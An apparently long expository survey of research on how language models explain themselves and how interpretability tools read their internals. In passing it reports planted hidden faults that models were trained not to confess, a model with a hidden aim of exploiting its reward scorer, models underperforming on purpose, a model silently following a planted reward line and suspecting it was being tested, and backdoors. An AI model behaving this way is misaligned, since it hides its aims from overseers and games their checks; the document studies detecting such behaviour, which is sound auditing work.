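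The delay may be specific to Qwen. In Gemma 4, reports either improved along with choices or stayed poor. As in Qwen, though, a copy of Gemma 4 that reported accurately stored its preferences low in the network. The researchers do not know why the preferences moved down during Qwen's training.

The delay also largely disappeared when Atkinson and colleagues let Qwen write visible reasoning before its report, though they tried this on only one training run. They do not explain why. Writing may let information from the upper layers get back to the lower ones. The model could write down which washing machine it would pick in a few hypothetical choices, then take that text in at the bottom layer. It would then infer its preferences from its own behaviour, as an outside observer could.

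### Comparing the choice with the report

A report can be accurate without being grounded, that is, without arising from the process it describes. Atkinson and colleagues looked for a way to detect grounding inside the network. They trained 32 pairs of new adapters, each pair on one new character, with one adapter built on the early copy of Qwen and the other on the later copy. All 64 adapters chose well, but only those built on the later copy gave accurate reports.

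They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choice, and how much it contributed to the report. This produced two long lists of numbers, d and r, which they compared by the angle between them:

similarity = (d · r) / (|d| |r|)

With only three parts, contributions of (3, 1, 0) to the choice and (2, 1, 0) to the report have a cosine similarity of 7/7.07, or 0.99, because the same parts contribute most to both. If the contributions to the report were (0, 1, 3), the similarity would be 1/10, or 0.1.

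The average was 0.34 for the adapters with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate group, the parts that mattered most for both the choice and the report were in layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate group, the report again depended most on layer 38, but the choice depended most on layer 49, so the report drew on a part of the network that did not hold the preference.

These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also tested them directly. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate adapters needed between a twelfth and an eighth as many parts as the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. Many of the same parts therefore served both the choice and the report, which is evidence against the worry that training had stored a habit and a separate fact.

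The test is attractive because nobody has to read the report or know the right answer, so it could in principle apply to claims that no one can check from outside. So far it can distinguish groups but not individual models, because the scores overlap. Within a single copy of Qwen, the correlation between a character's similarity score and the accuracy of the report about that character was only 0.2. A high score is good evidence that a report is accurate, but a low score is weak evidence that it is inaccurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate adapter with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but have no connection to the process they describe.

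These reports all describe lasting preferences, not the reasons for particular choices. The difference is small when a decision is a sum of five terms. Someone who knows how heavily Macbeth weighs each feature can work out why he chose one condo over another, just as the loan applicant could with the lender's rule. But if a network's use of debt depends on everything else in the application, no short list of preferences describes it, and a model would have to report what happened in that particular case.

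## Training a network to explain itself

Developers usually teach a model a skill by showing it right answers, but nobody has right answers for explanations. Explanations written by people would only teach it what people tend to say, which was the problem with a captioner trained on radiologists' notes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds that no fixed set of answers would stay correct. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the particular model behaves, and training changes that behaviour, so the right answers have to come from the network.

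### Answers from measurements

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their answers from experiments. They call the network under study the target, and train an explainer, which can start as a copy of the target, to answer questions about it. For each question q about the target M, an outside procedure T finds the answer, and training makes that answer more probable:

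loss = −average of log p(T(M, q) | q)

If the explainer gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, its loss on that question is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

Some questions asked what a feature represents. A feature is a direction in the activations that stands for something in the input. For example, one that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might stand for city names. Li and colleagues inserted the direction into the explainer's question in place of a word's embedding and trained the explainer to reply with a description of the feature. The reference descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database, and were written by a language model that had read passages that activated each feature.

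Other questions were about the results of interventions. Given "Paris is the capital of", the target answers "France". Li and colleagues replaced some of the target's activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In a third task, they added a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question and asked the explainer how the target's answer would change without it. The hint experiments described earlier used such cases to detect unfaithful explanations, whereas Li and colleagues used them to train the explainer.

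The table shows how often each explainer's prediction was right in every part.

| Target | Explainer | Swapped activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 41.7% | 56.7% |

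Training made a large difference, and each model learned to explain itself better than the other model learned to explain it. But a copy of Qwen may not need to examine its own internal workings to predict what Qwen would answer without a hint, because it can answer the question without the hint and report that answer. In the swapping task, Qwen was still right 59.9% of the time when Li and colleagues left the swapped-in activation out of its question, so it evidently based most of its predictions on the text.

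### The same model or a similar one

Li and colleagues present their results as evidence of privileged access, which Barez and colleagues list among their field's core hypotheses. We can examine this claim more closely using the feature descriptions, because here several models related to the target, Llama-3.1-8B, also served as explainers.

| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | Score on features | Score on whole activations |
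|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | none | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | same model | 40.1 | 43.3 |

For the feature score, a language model rated how closely each description matched the reference, out of 100. The lookup copies the description of the most similar feature in the training data. The last column measures how well a simulator could predict, from the description alone, which words in a text would produce a similar activation. This test is harder because the explainers were not trained on whole activations.

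Llama-3.1-8B clearly beats Qwen, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and similar training, does just as well. The scores therefore show only that an explainer does better when its activations resemble the target's, not that it has privileged access. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 on features, but 74.1 once Li and colleagues gave it a mapping, fitted in advance, between the target's activations and its own. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, a version of it trained to follow instructions scored 57.1, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5. The intervention tasks can't show whether a model has privileged access, because Li and colleagues used them to compare only Qwen and Llama, which are not closely related.

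In practice, a near-copy may even be preferable. Li and colleagues kept the target frozen and trained only the explainer, so they acknowledge that "self-explanation" is a loose term for what they did. A hospital could train such a copy to explain its diagnostic model without risk of changing the diagnoses. An explainer similar to its target also needs less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own final score.

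The scores are a weak point because they depend on reference labels that can be vague or wrong. Li and colleagues reviewed 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero and attributed only about 27 of the failures to the explainer's own mistakes, and more than 40 to the reference label. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", but Neuronpedia's label for it was about technical and computational terms. The trained explainer correctly described it as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". An explainer can therefore overcome random errors in its training labels, though it would presumably learn consistent ones.

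### Explanations that keep up with the model

Getting a model to explain itself in ordinary use requires training that model rather than a copy. The training will change the model's behaviour, so explanations that were true at the start may become false. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that under certain conditions the model's explanations match its current behaviour, although one would expect them to match its earlier behaviour.

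They recorded a model's answers to questions with and without some cue, and turned each pair into an explanation, such as "If the hint were removed, the answer would change to B". They trained the model on these explanations, and at the same time penalised it for departing from its original behaviour:

loss = −log p(explanation | question) + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and λ sets how much weight that gets. Suppose the original model gave A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and the model now gives each 0.5. The KL term is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed.

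The penalty reduced the drift but did not stop it. Suppose a model used to answer A when given a hint towards A, and B without the hint. It might now answer B either way. From its training, we would expect it to say "the answer would change to B" if the hint were removed, but the correct explanation is now "the answer would stay B". On new questions where the old and new explanations differed, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about whether people in Reddit stories had behaved badly, where the cue was an instruction that framed the story in the first or third person. It was 63% in a task about refusing requests, where the cue was the user's stated role, such as an assistant at an after-school programme.

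Without the penalty the result reversed, and the model described its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. In the hint task, only about 54% of its pairs of answers still matched the original model's, compared with about 86% when the penalty applied. Guo and colleagues suspect that a coupled model explains its behaviour by reusing the computation that produces it. This would account for the penalty's effect. A model that has changed little can get most of its training examples right by drawing on its current behaviour, and will keep doing so even where the examples are out of date. That method would produce too many errors in a model that has changed a lot, so it has to learn its original behaviour separately.

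To test the idea, Guo and colleagues transplanted activations from one question to another, at many layers and tokens, and measured how much each transplant changed the answer and how much it changed the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the coupled model, 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty, and 0.20 in the original model.

They also trained a fresh copy of the original model on correct explanations of the coupled model's current behaviour, a comparison that Li and colleagues had not made. The copy explained the coupled model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the coupled model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time, even though the explanations it was trained on were out of date. This is better evidence of privileged access than the feature descriptions provide, because the copy started out identical to the coupled model and was trained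 on more accurate explanations.

It is less clear how much the training explanations can disagree with the model's behaviour before the method fails. Guo and colleagues relabelled the examples at every step so that a chosen share was true of the current model and the rest were random errors. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were true, but not at 60%. Yet Qwen also became coupled when they trained it entirely on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases, although Qwen's accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. A high learning rate, which makes a model drift further, widened the gap in favour of current behaviour, although the theory predicts the opposite. Guo and colleagues report this as counter-evidence and consider their account incomplete.

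If coupling is reliable, developers could teach a model once to explain itself, and its explanations would follow later changes in its behavior. Guo and colleagues added nonsense science questions with made-up answers to the training data, but no explanations for them. The model learned the answers and correctly explained how hints affected it on 90.5% of these questions. Its explanations also tracked changes caused by training on warm, empathetic conversation, which tends to make models more sycophantic.

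The method needs varied behaviour to learn from. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request yields the same explanation every time, "the answer would stay a refusal", and can score well by repeating it. Guo and colleagues also trained each model on a single kind of cue. Before training, the original model gave correct explanations only 14–18% of the time on the three tasks. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at editing an input so that their own answer changes, so some of the skill may come with size.

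### Habits planted in advance

An auditor has to suspect a cause before she can ask any of these questions. If she doesn't know there is a hint, for example, she can't ask what would happen without it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to answer the more open question of whether they have any unusual habits. The researchers had planted the habits, so they knew the right answers.

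They made hundreds of variants of Llama-3.3-70B, each with its own peculiarity, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or playing down fire risks. Then they trained a single adapter, which they attached to each variant in turn until it described its own habit. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) states the task in general form:

θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ

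θ₀ stands for the original weights, θᵢ for those of variant i, and τᵢ for the difference, which the adapter has to make the variant describe. Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage of training to discourage invented habits. A language model scored each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy, and the adapter learned to prefer reports that scored at least 7 to reports that scored at least two points lower.

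They tried the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden faults that their makers had trained them not to confess. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool. Larger models again did better, with accuracy on new examples of familiar kinds of habit rising from 37.7% for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion.

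The adapter was less successful at revealing the aim behind a model's habits. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to a model with 52 odd preferences, all of which served the hidden aim of exploiting biases in the automatic scorer used in its training. The model revealed 16 of the preferences, compared with two without the adapter, but never mentioned the aim. False alarms are also common. Models trained to underperform on purpose reported something of the kind in 33.0% of their answers, but other misaligned models also did so in 15.8% of theirs. And reporting a habit, such as Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings, doesn't explain why a model gave a particular answer.

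### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Training on measured effects, altered inputs or planted habits is limited to questions that researchers can already answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a way to train without correct explanations to learn from. The method assumes that if a description captures what is in an activation, a network should be able to rebuild the activation from the description.

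The method uses two further copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces a list of numbers, which training tries to bring as close as possible to the original activation h:

loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

The two copies learn differently. The reconstructor adjusts its weights directly to reduce the error. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to the best reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report progress as the share of variance explained:

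FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and their mean, and 0.15 between the activations and their reconstructions, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and write what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training both copies on these summaries gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reconstruction training then raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. So the method starts from plausible text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that they deliberately gave Claude leading instructions and did not study the resulting biases carefully.

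### What the descriptions revealed

Anthropic used the method to examine new Claude models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers guessed that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" native language. They then found the cause, a batch of training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language.

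In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. Tracing the features involved, as Anthropic had done for 36 + 59, supported this.

The descriptions also showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports these signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% from a set of programming problems and less than 1% from ordinary conversations. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any of those tokens mentioned a test, so a larger sample would have produced higher rates. The rates are useful for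 comparison, but they do not measure how strongly Claude suspected a test.

In an auditing experiment, AI investigators looked for a hidden aim in a Claude model, of the same kind that the introspection adapter had failed to find. Investigators who had the descriptions, but not the model's training data, identified the aim in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for investigators with other tools. The descriptions did not help them find significantly more of the individual habits. The adapter seems better for listing habits and the descriptions for connecting them, though the two experiments used different models and rules.

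Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to test whether its words correspond to anything the model uses. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then took the description of an activation at the end of that line, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. The description had therefore captured something that affected the answer. However, the setting was artificial, and the model's original behaviour was so sensitive to details that it did not recur in the public version.

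### False descriptions that still work

The descriptions also contain invented details. One included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", but the prompt contained nothing like it. Another, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. Readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but they have no text against which to check a claim that the model is thinking about deception.

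The loss does not penalise false statements. Imagine a verbalizer for a lender's network that writes "the applicant lives in Vienna" whenever an applicant's debt is high, wherever she lives. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to map "Vienna" to high debt and rebuild the activation perfectly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a successful reconstruction proves that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, and that a false description can contain enough information too.

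Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction suffered only slightly, so the information was not hidden in the choice or order of words. But the Vienna code would survive translation into French. The text can also become unreadable. In some early runs without the initial summaries, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Even in the successful runs, the writing got steadily worse.

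Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each statement c in a description z:

grounding of c = score(z) − score(z with c changed to something false)

An autoencoder for a Qwen model had a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a detectable difference to the score. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto concludes that the score comes from the general gist and that the details don't contribute to it. Many of the details were not in the activation, so the verbalizer could only have guessed them.

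Dingeto then trained small autoencoders on artificial stories in which every fact was known, and codes like the Vienna one appeared in all five standard runs. He detected them by giving the descriptions to a second reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. The second reconstructor could still use the true statements, but the coded ones lost most of their effect. This is a sensible check for any autoencoder, because a code shared only by two networks is no use to any other reader, including a human.

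Researchers have proposed several repairs. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, have the reconstructor predict the range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single best guess. A vague description and a precise one can lead to the same best guess, but the precise one fits fewer activations. In three families of models, this slowed the growth of false claims and bad writing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims with a set of changes that included drawing on several layers and tokens at once. They also found that long training can make the descriptions worse at some auditing tasks, including some on which they had at first improved. Optimising the reconstruction score further therefore does not reliably improve explanations.

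Dingeto's remedy is to train the target with added classifiers that reward it for keeping chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In a small language model, a separately trained classifier could then rank the verbalizer's true claims about those facts above its false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the remedy. The verbalizer still stated the facts correctly less than half the time, so the remedy helped more with checking descriptions than with writing them. Someone also has to choose the facts in advance, a limitation that reconstruction was meant to remove.

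### Unasked questions and absent listeners

A model trained to answer specific questions about what influences its decisions may not give the same information when someone simply asks why. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, training raised the correlation between models' predictions of how much parts of an input influenced them and the actual influence from near zero to over 0.66. The same models still struggled to mention the factors they had correctly identified when asked to explain their decisions. A lender's model could correctly report that district matters when asked about districts, but cite debt to every applicant who asks for the reason.

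Autoencoders don't need a question, but they describe only what one activation at one layer contains, not what the network does with it. A description might include both the applicant's district and the coming refusal without indicating whether one led to the other. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a variant that would describe in words what happens between an earlier layer and a later one.

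Some of what an activation contains may have no description in ordinary language. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say part of it may be impossible to put into words. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model may be unable to name the backdoor even though other methods can detect it. Training on reference descriptions has the same limit, because Neuronpedia's labels are English phrases generated by another language model. A verbalizer trained to convey something it has no word for might reuse an existing word, as Gemma did with "lack", and a reader would have no way of knowing.

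None of these objectives takes into account the person who asked for the explanation. The verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens on a single activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token loan application at one layer could take half a million tokens. Someone has to pick out the sentence the applicant needs, given what she already believes. Training the model to satisfy her would bring back the incentive to sound plausible. It would be safer to test candidate explanations against the network first, then let the model adapt its answer to her only by choosing among those that pass.

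## Reading an explanation from the weights

An investigator who doubts a model's account of itself can try to read its reasons from the weights and activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can print these numbers, but there are too many to read. Llama-3.1-8B, which Li and colleagues trained to describe its own features, has 8 billion weights. To process one token, it multiplies nearly every weight by an activation and adds up the products, which takes roughly 16 billion operations. Reading through those operations at one per second would take about 500 years.

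The full list would be a faithful account of how the model chose that token, but it would explain nothing to a human. Any usable explanation therefore has to leave almost everything out. Sarkar argued in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) that explanations are lossy compression. Too much information overwhelms people, so an explanation can't grow with the model. A 100-word explanation holds about 1,000 bits of information. The weights of Llama-3.1-8B, at 16 bits each, hold 128 billion bits, over 100 million times as much.

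An explanation can leave things out and still be true. Sarkar's example is the flow of liquids, which physicists can often model well with equations that ignore individual particles. The equations work because the details they omit hardly affect the flow. To explain a network, we would need a similar description, one short enough to understand that still includes whatever determined the output.

### A network that people could read

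Researchers have found such a description for some very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one network adds numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the others right, so it must have learned a general method.

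The method turns numbers into angles. The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding b means turning by a further angle wb, which the network does with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

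It then compares the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For 100 + 50 and c = 37, the angle is 113w, which is k turns, so 37 gets the highest score.

A single value of k would leave little margin for error. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of the 113 steps in a whole turn. The network therefore adds the cosines for five values of k, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores 1.4.

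Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made its errors much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The network computes 113 scores for each pair, or about 1.4 million in all, and a formula with five fitted coefficients explains 95% of their variance. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's cut the loss to about a fifth of its original value, so the formula had left out almost nothing that helped the network add.

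The researchers could read the network partly because the concepts they needed already existed. They saw repeating patterns in the weights and could analyse them with sines and cosines, which mathematicians have used for that purpose for two centuries. Nobody had a comparable vocabulary for the ideas that the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that earlier work, including this account, had described the network's middle layer only by running it on every possible input, which doesn't explain how the layer works. For a layer of this size, that takes roughly 840 million operations. The paper shows that the layer approximates an integral, much as adding up thin strips approximates the area under a curve. It aims for a check that takes only about one operation for each weight and each input, or some 78,000 in total.

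An explanation of one network may not apply to another that does the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports findings that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues also needed a great deal of manual work to explain how a network does one simple task, and they warn that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks.

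### Splitting activations into features

In a language model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so examining neurons one at a time reveals little. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to build a dictionary of features. It converts a set of activations h into a list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the list:

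ĥ = Wz + b

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

W holds one direction for each feature, and b is a constant. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of features. Suppose λ is 0.1. Ten features with a strength of 1 that rebuild the activations perfectly give a loss of 1.0. Two such features that leave a squared error of 0.5 give a loss of 0.7, so minimising the loss favours the shorter list, even though it leaves out part of the activations.

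The features in such a dictionary are not always reliable. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that fails to activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. An auditor who monitors a feature for one district of a city might therefore wrongly conclude that a lender's network had not represented where an applicant lived, when a feature for the applicant's street was active instead.

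The dictionary also depends on chance. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary, and an unusual decision may well depend on a rare one. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to present a dictionary as one valid approximation rather than as the network's true features.

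### Following a decision through the network

To trace how features lead to a decision, researchers at Anthropic developed the method they describe in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which also revealed how Claude added 36 and 59. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which copies information between tokens, and a block of neurons that processes each token separately. The method replaces the blocks of neurons with something easier to read:

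1. Train a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the outputs of these blocks using only a few active features at a time. A feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the original model on a prompt and record which tokens attention copies from and how the model rescales its activations.
3. Run the model with the substitute in place, holding the recorded values fixed and adding an error term at each layer to make up any difference from the original.
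4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
5. Remove weak connections and group features that have similar roles.

With the recorded values fixed, the contributions simply add up. Leaving out constants and the direct effect of the prompt's words,

input to feature t = Σ zₛwₛₜ + contribution of the error terms

where zₛ is the strength of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the effect of one unit of s on t. Suppose a feature for "refuse the loan" receives 0.8 from a feature for high debt, 0.5 from one for missed payments, −0.3 from one for income and 0.4 from the error terms. The total is 1.4, but the readable features account for only 1.0. The other 0.4 came from something in the original network that the substitute failed to capture.

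The error terms also limit what the graph can predict. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the altered model behaves exactly like the original only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. Barez and colleagues report that when the substitute was used without these corrections in an 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. A graph that describes one refusal well may therefore be a poor guide to the decision on the next application.

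The method also holds attention fixed, so the graph can show that information from the word "Vienna" contributed to a refusal, but not why the network copied information from that word. That reason could matter most to an applicant who suspects that her address counted against her.

The graphs are also large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits each one to the 7,500 most influential features, and even then it often needs more pruning before a person can read it. Each graph explains only one token, so explaining a complete answer may take hundreds of graphs. *ADAG* (2026) automates much of this work. It traces individual neurons, groups those that play similar roles and describes each group in ordinary language, but someone still has to check that the descriptions are faithful.

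### Testing a circuit

A traced circuit is a hypothesis until someone tests it on the original model. In activation patching, researchers replace the activations of some components S with those from another input, and see what changes:

effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

M might be the gap between the network's scores for "refuse" and "approve". Suppose the gap is normally 10. If it falls to 3 when researchers replace the circuit's activations, 70% of the behaviour depended on the circuit. If it is 7.5 when they keep the circuit's activations and replace all the others, the circuit can produce 75% of the behaviour by itself.

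Testing every connection requires a run of the network for each one. A faster method estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each activation by the slope of M. These estimates can be wrong when an effect is not proportional to the change, so researchers still need to test the most important connections directly.

According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. They add that components outside the circuit may handle edge cases. This is a problem because people are especially likely to ask for explanations of unusual cases.

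Their survey also criticises how researchers evaluate these methods. Many papers report carefully selected examples and leave out the failures, or omit comparisons with simpler methods. Researchers often show that people can understand a result but pay less attention to whether it matches the mechanism, which rewards "explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful". Barez and colleagues propose judging methods on causal effects, completeness and stability, and on whether the explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour.

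### Knowledge that may not compress

Better tools may close some of these gaps, but they can't find a short description if none exists. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that there may be none for networks that do complicated tasks. They point out that a tic-tac-toe player who follows three rules will never lose, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, although people have long tried to write instructional books. Any small set of rules omits others that still matter a great deal. A network that plays Go well presumably has to reflect this complexity.

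Recognising objects may be similar. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No general principle implies these facts, so a person or a network has to learn and store them. Lillicrap and Kording reported that researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people couldn't understand the smaller versions either.

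They also doubt that equations like those for liquids and gases could describe the mind. Temperature and pressure can describe a gas because its atoms are all alike and their past soon stops affecting them, whereas each brain cell may be unique and reflect a lifetime of experience. The same objection applies to a network's weights, since each can store something different.

Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks learn, since the code that defines and trains one can fit in fewer than 100 lines. This would help explain how a network acquired its abilities. But every decision a lender's network makes comes from the same training code, so that code cannot explain why the network refused one applicant and approved her neighbour.

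*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a reason for more optimism. A network that succeeds on examples it has never seen must have learned regularities, which make a short description possible. For example, the network that adds modulo 113 uses a general method that needs five frequencies instead of 12,769 memorised answers. But the description may still be too long for a person to understand. One a thousand times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B would still contain 8 million numbers.

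Lillicrap and Kording present their view as a conjecture and accept that people may one day understand such networks. Their argument also concerns descriptions complete enough to do the whole system's job. To explain why a network labelled one photograph "balloon", we may need to mention only the round shape and the string, not the clowns or the song.

### The search for the smallest circuit

A short explanation may exist but take too long to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed this problem for networks made up of simple layers of neurons. They call a set of neurons C a sufficient circuit for an input x if it produces the same output by itself as the whole network M:

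C(x) = M(x)

Trying every set of neurons is hopeless, because even 100 neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰. Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a circuit of a given size exists is NP-complete, even for a single input. No one knows a fast method that solves every case of such a problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is in a class they think is harder still. These problems generally stay hard even if the network is shallow, the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest, or the method only has to be right most of the time.

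These results describe the worst case, so a method could still work well on the networks people actually train, whose structure might make the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that are not faithful. They also show how to translate the search for a circuit on a single input into a standard logic problem, for which good solvers exist.

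An easier goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues define as a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential to it. They prove that a program can find one quickly. For example, if the program deletes neurons one by one in a fixed order, the output will normally change at some point. The neuron whose deletion changes it is essential to the circuit formed by that neuron and those not yet deleted. By repeatedly halving the part of the order that contains such a neuron, the program can find one among a million in about 20 runs.

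The circuit may also contain many neurons that make no difference, so an explanation based on it could include irrelevant factors. But checking a proposed reason is much easier than finding the smallest complete set of reasons. If a circuit suggests that an applicant's district mattered, a tester can change only the district and see whether the decision changes.

### Two reasons for one refusal

Such a test can fail if either of two causes would have been enough. Imagine that one neuron, h₁, equals 1 when an applicant has a high debt, and another, h₂, equals 1 when she lives in a certain district. The network refuses the loan if

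h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1

Suppose the applicant has high debt and lives in the district. Deleting either neuron doesn't change the decision, because the other still leads to a refusal. Each neuron is also a sufficient circuit by itself. The lender could publish the circuit that involves debt, and a regulator could publish an equally small and accurate one that involves the district.

The complete answer is that both were present and either would have led to a refusal. A tester can discover this by deleting both neurons together, but only if she suspects both. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours of real models depend on several redundant pathways. Adolfi and colleagues proved that checking for such backups is also hard in general, though manageable when only a few neurons are suspected. With ten neurons, for instance, a tester would have 1,023 combinations to delete.

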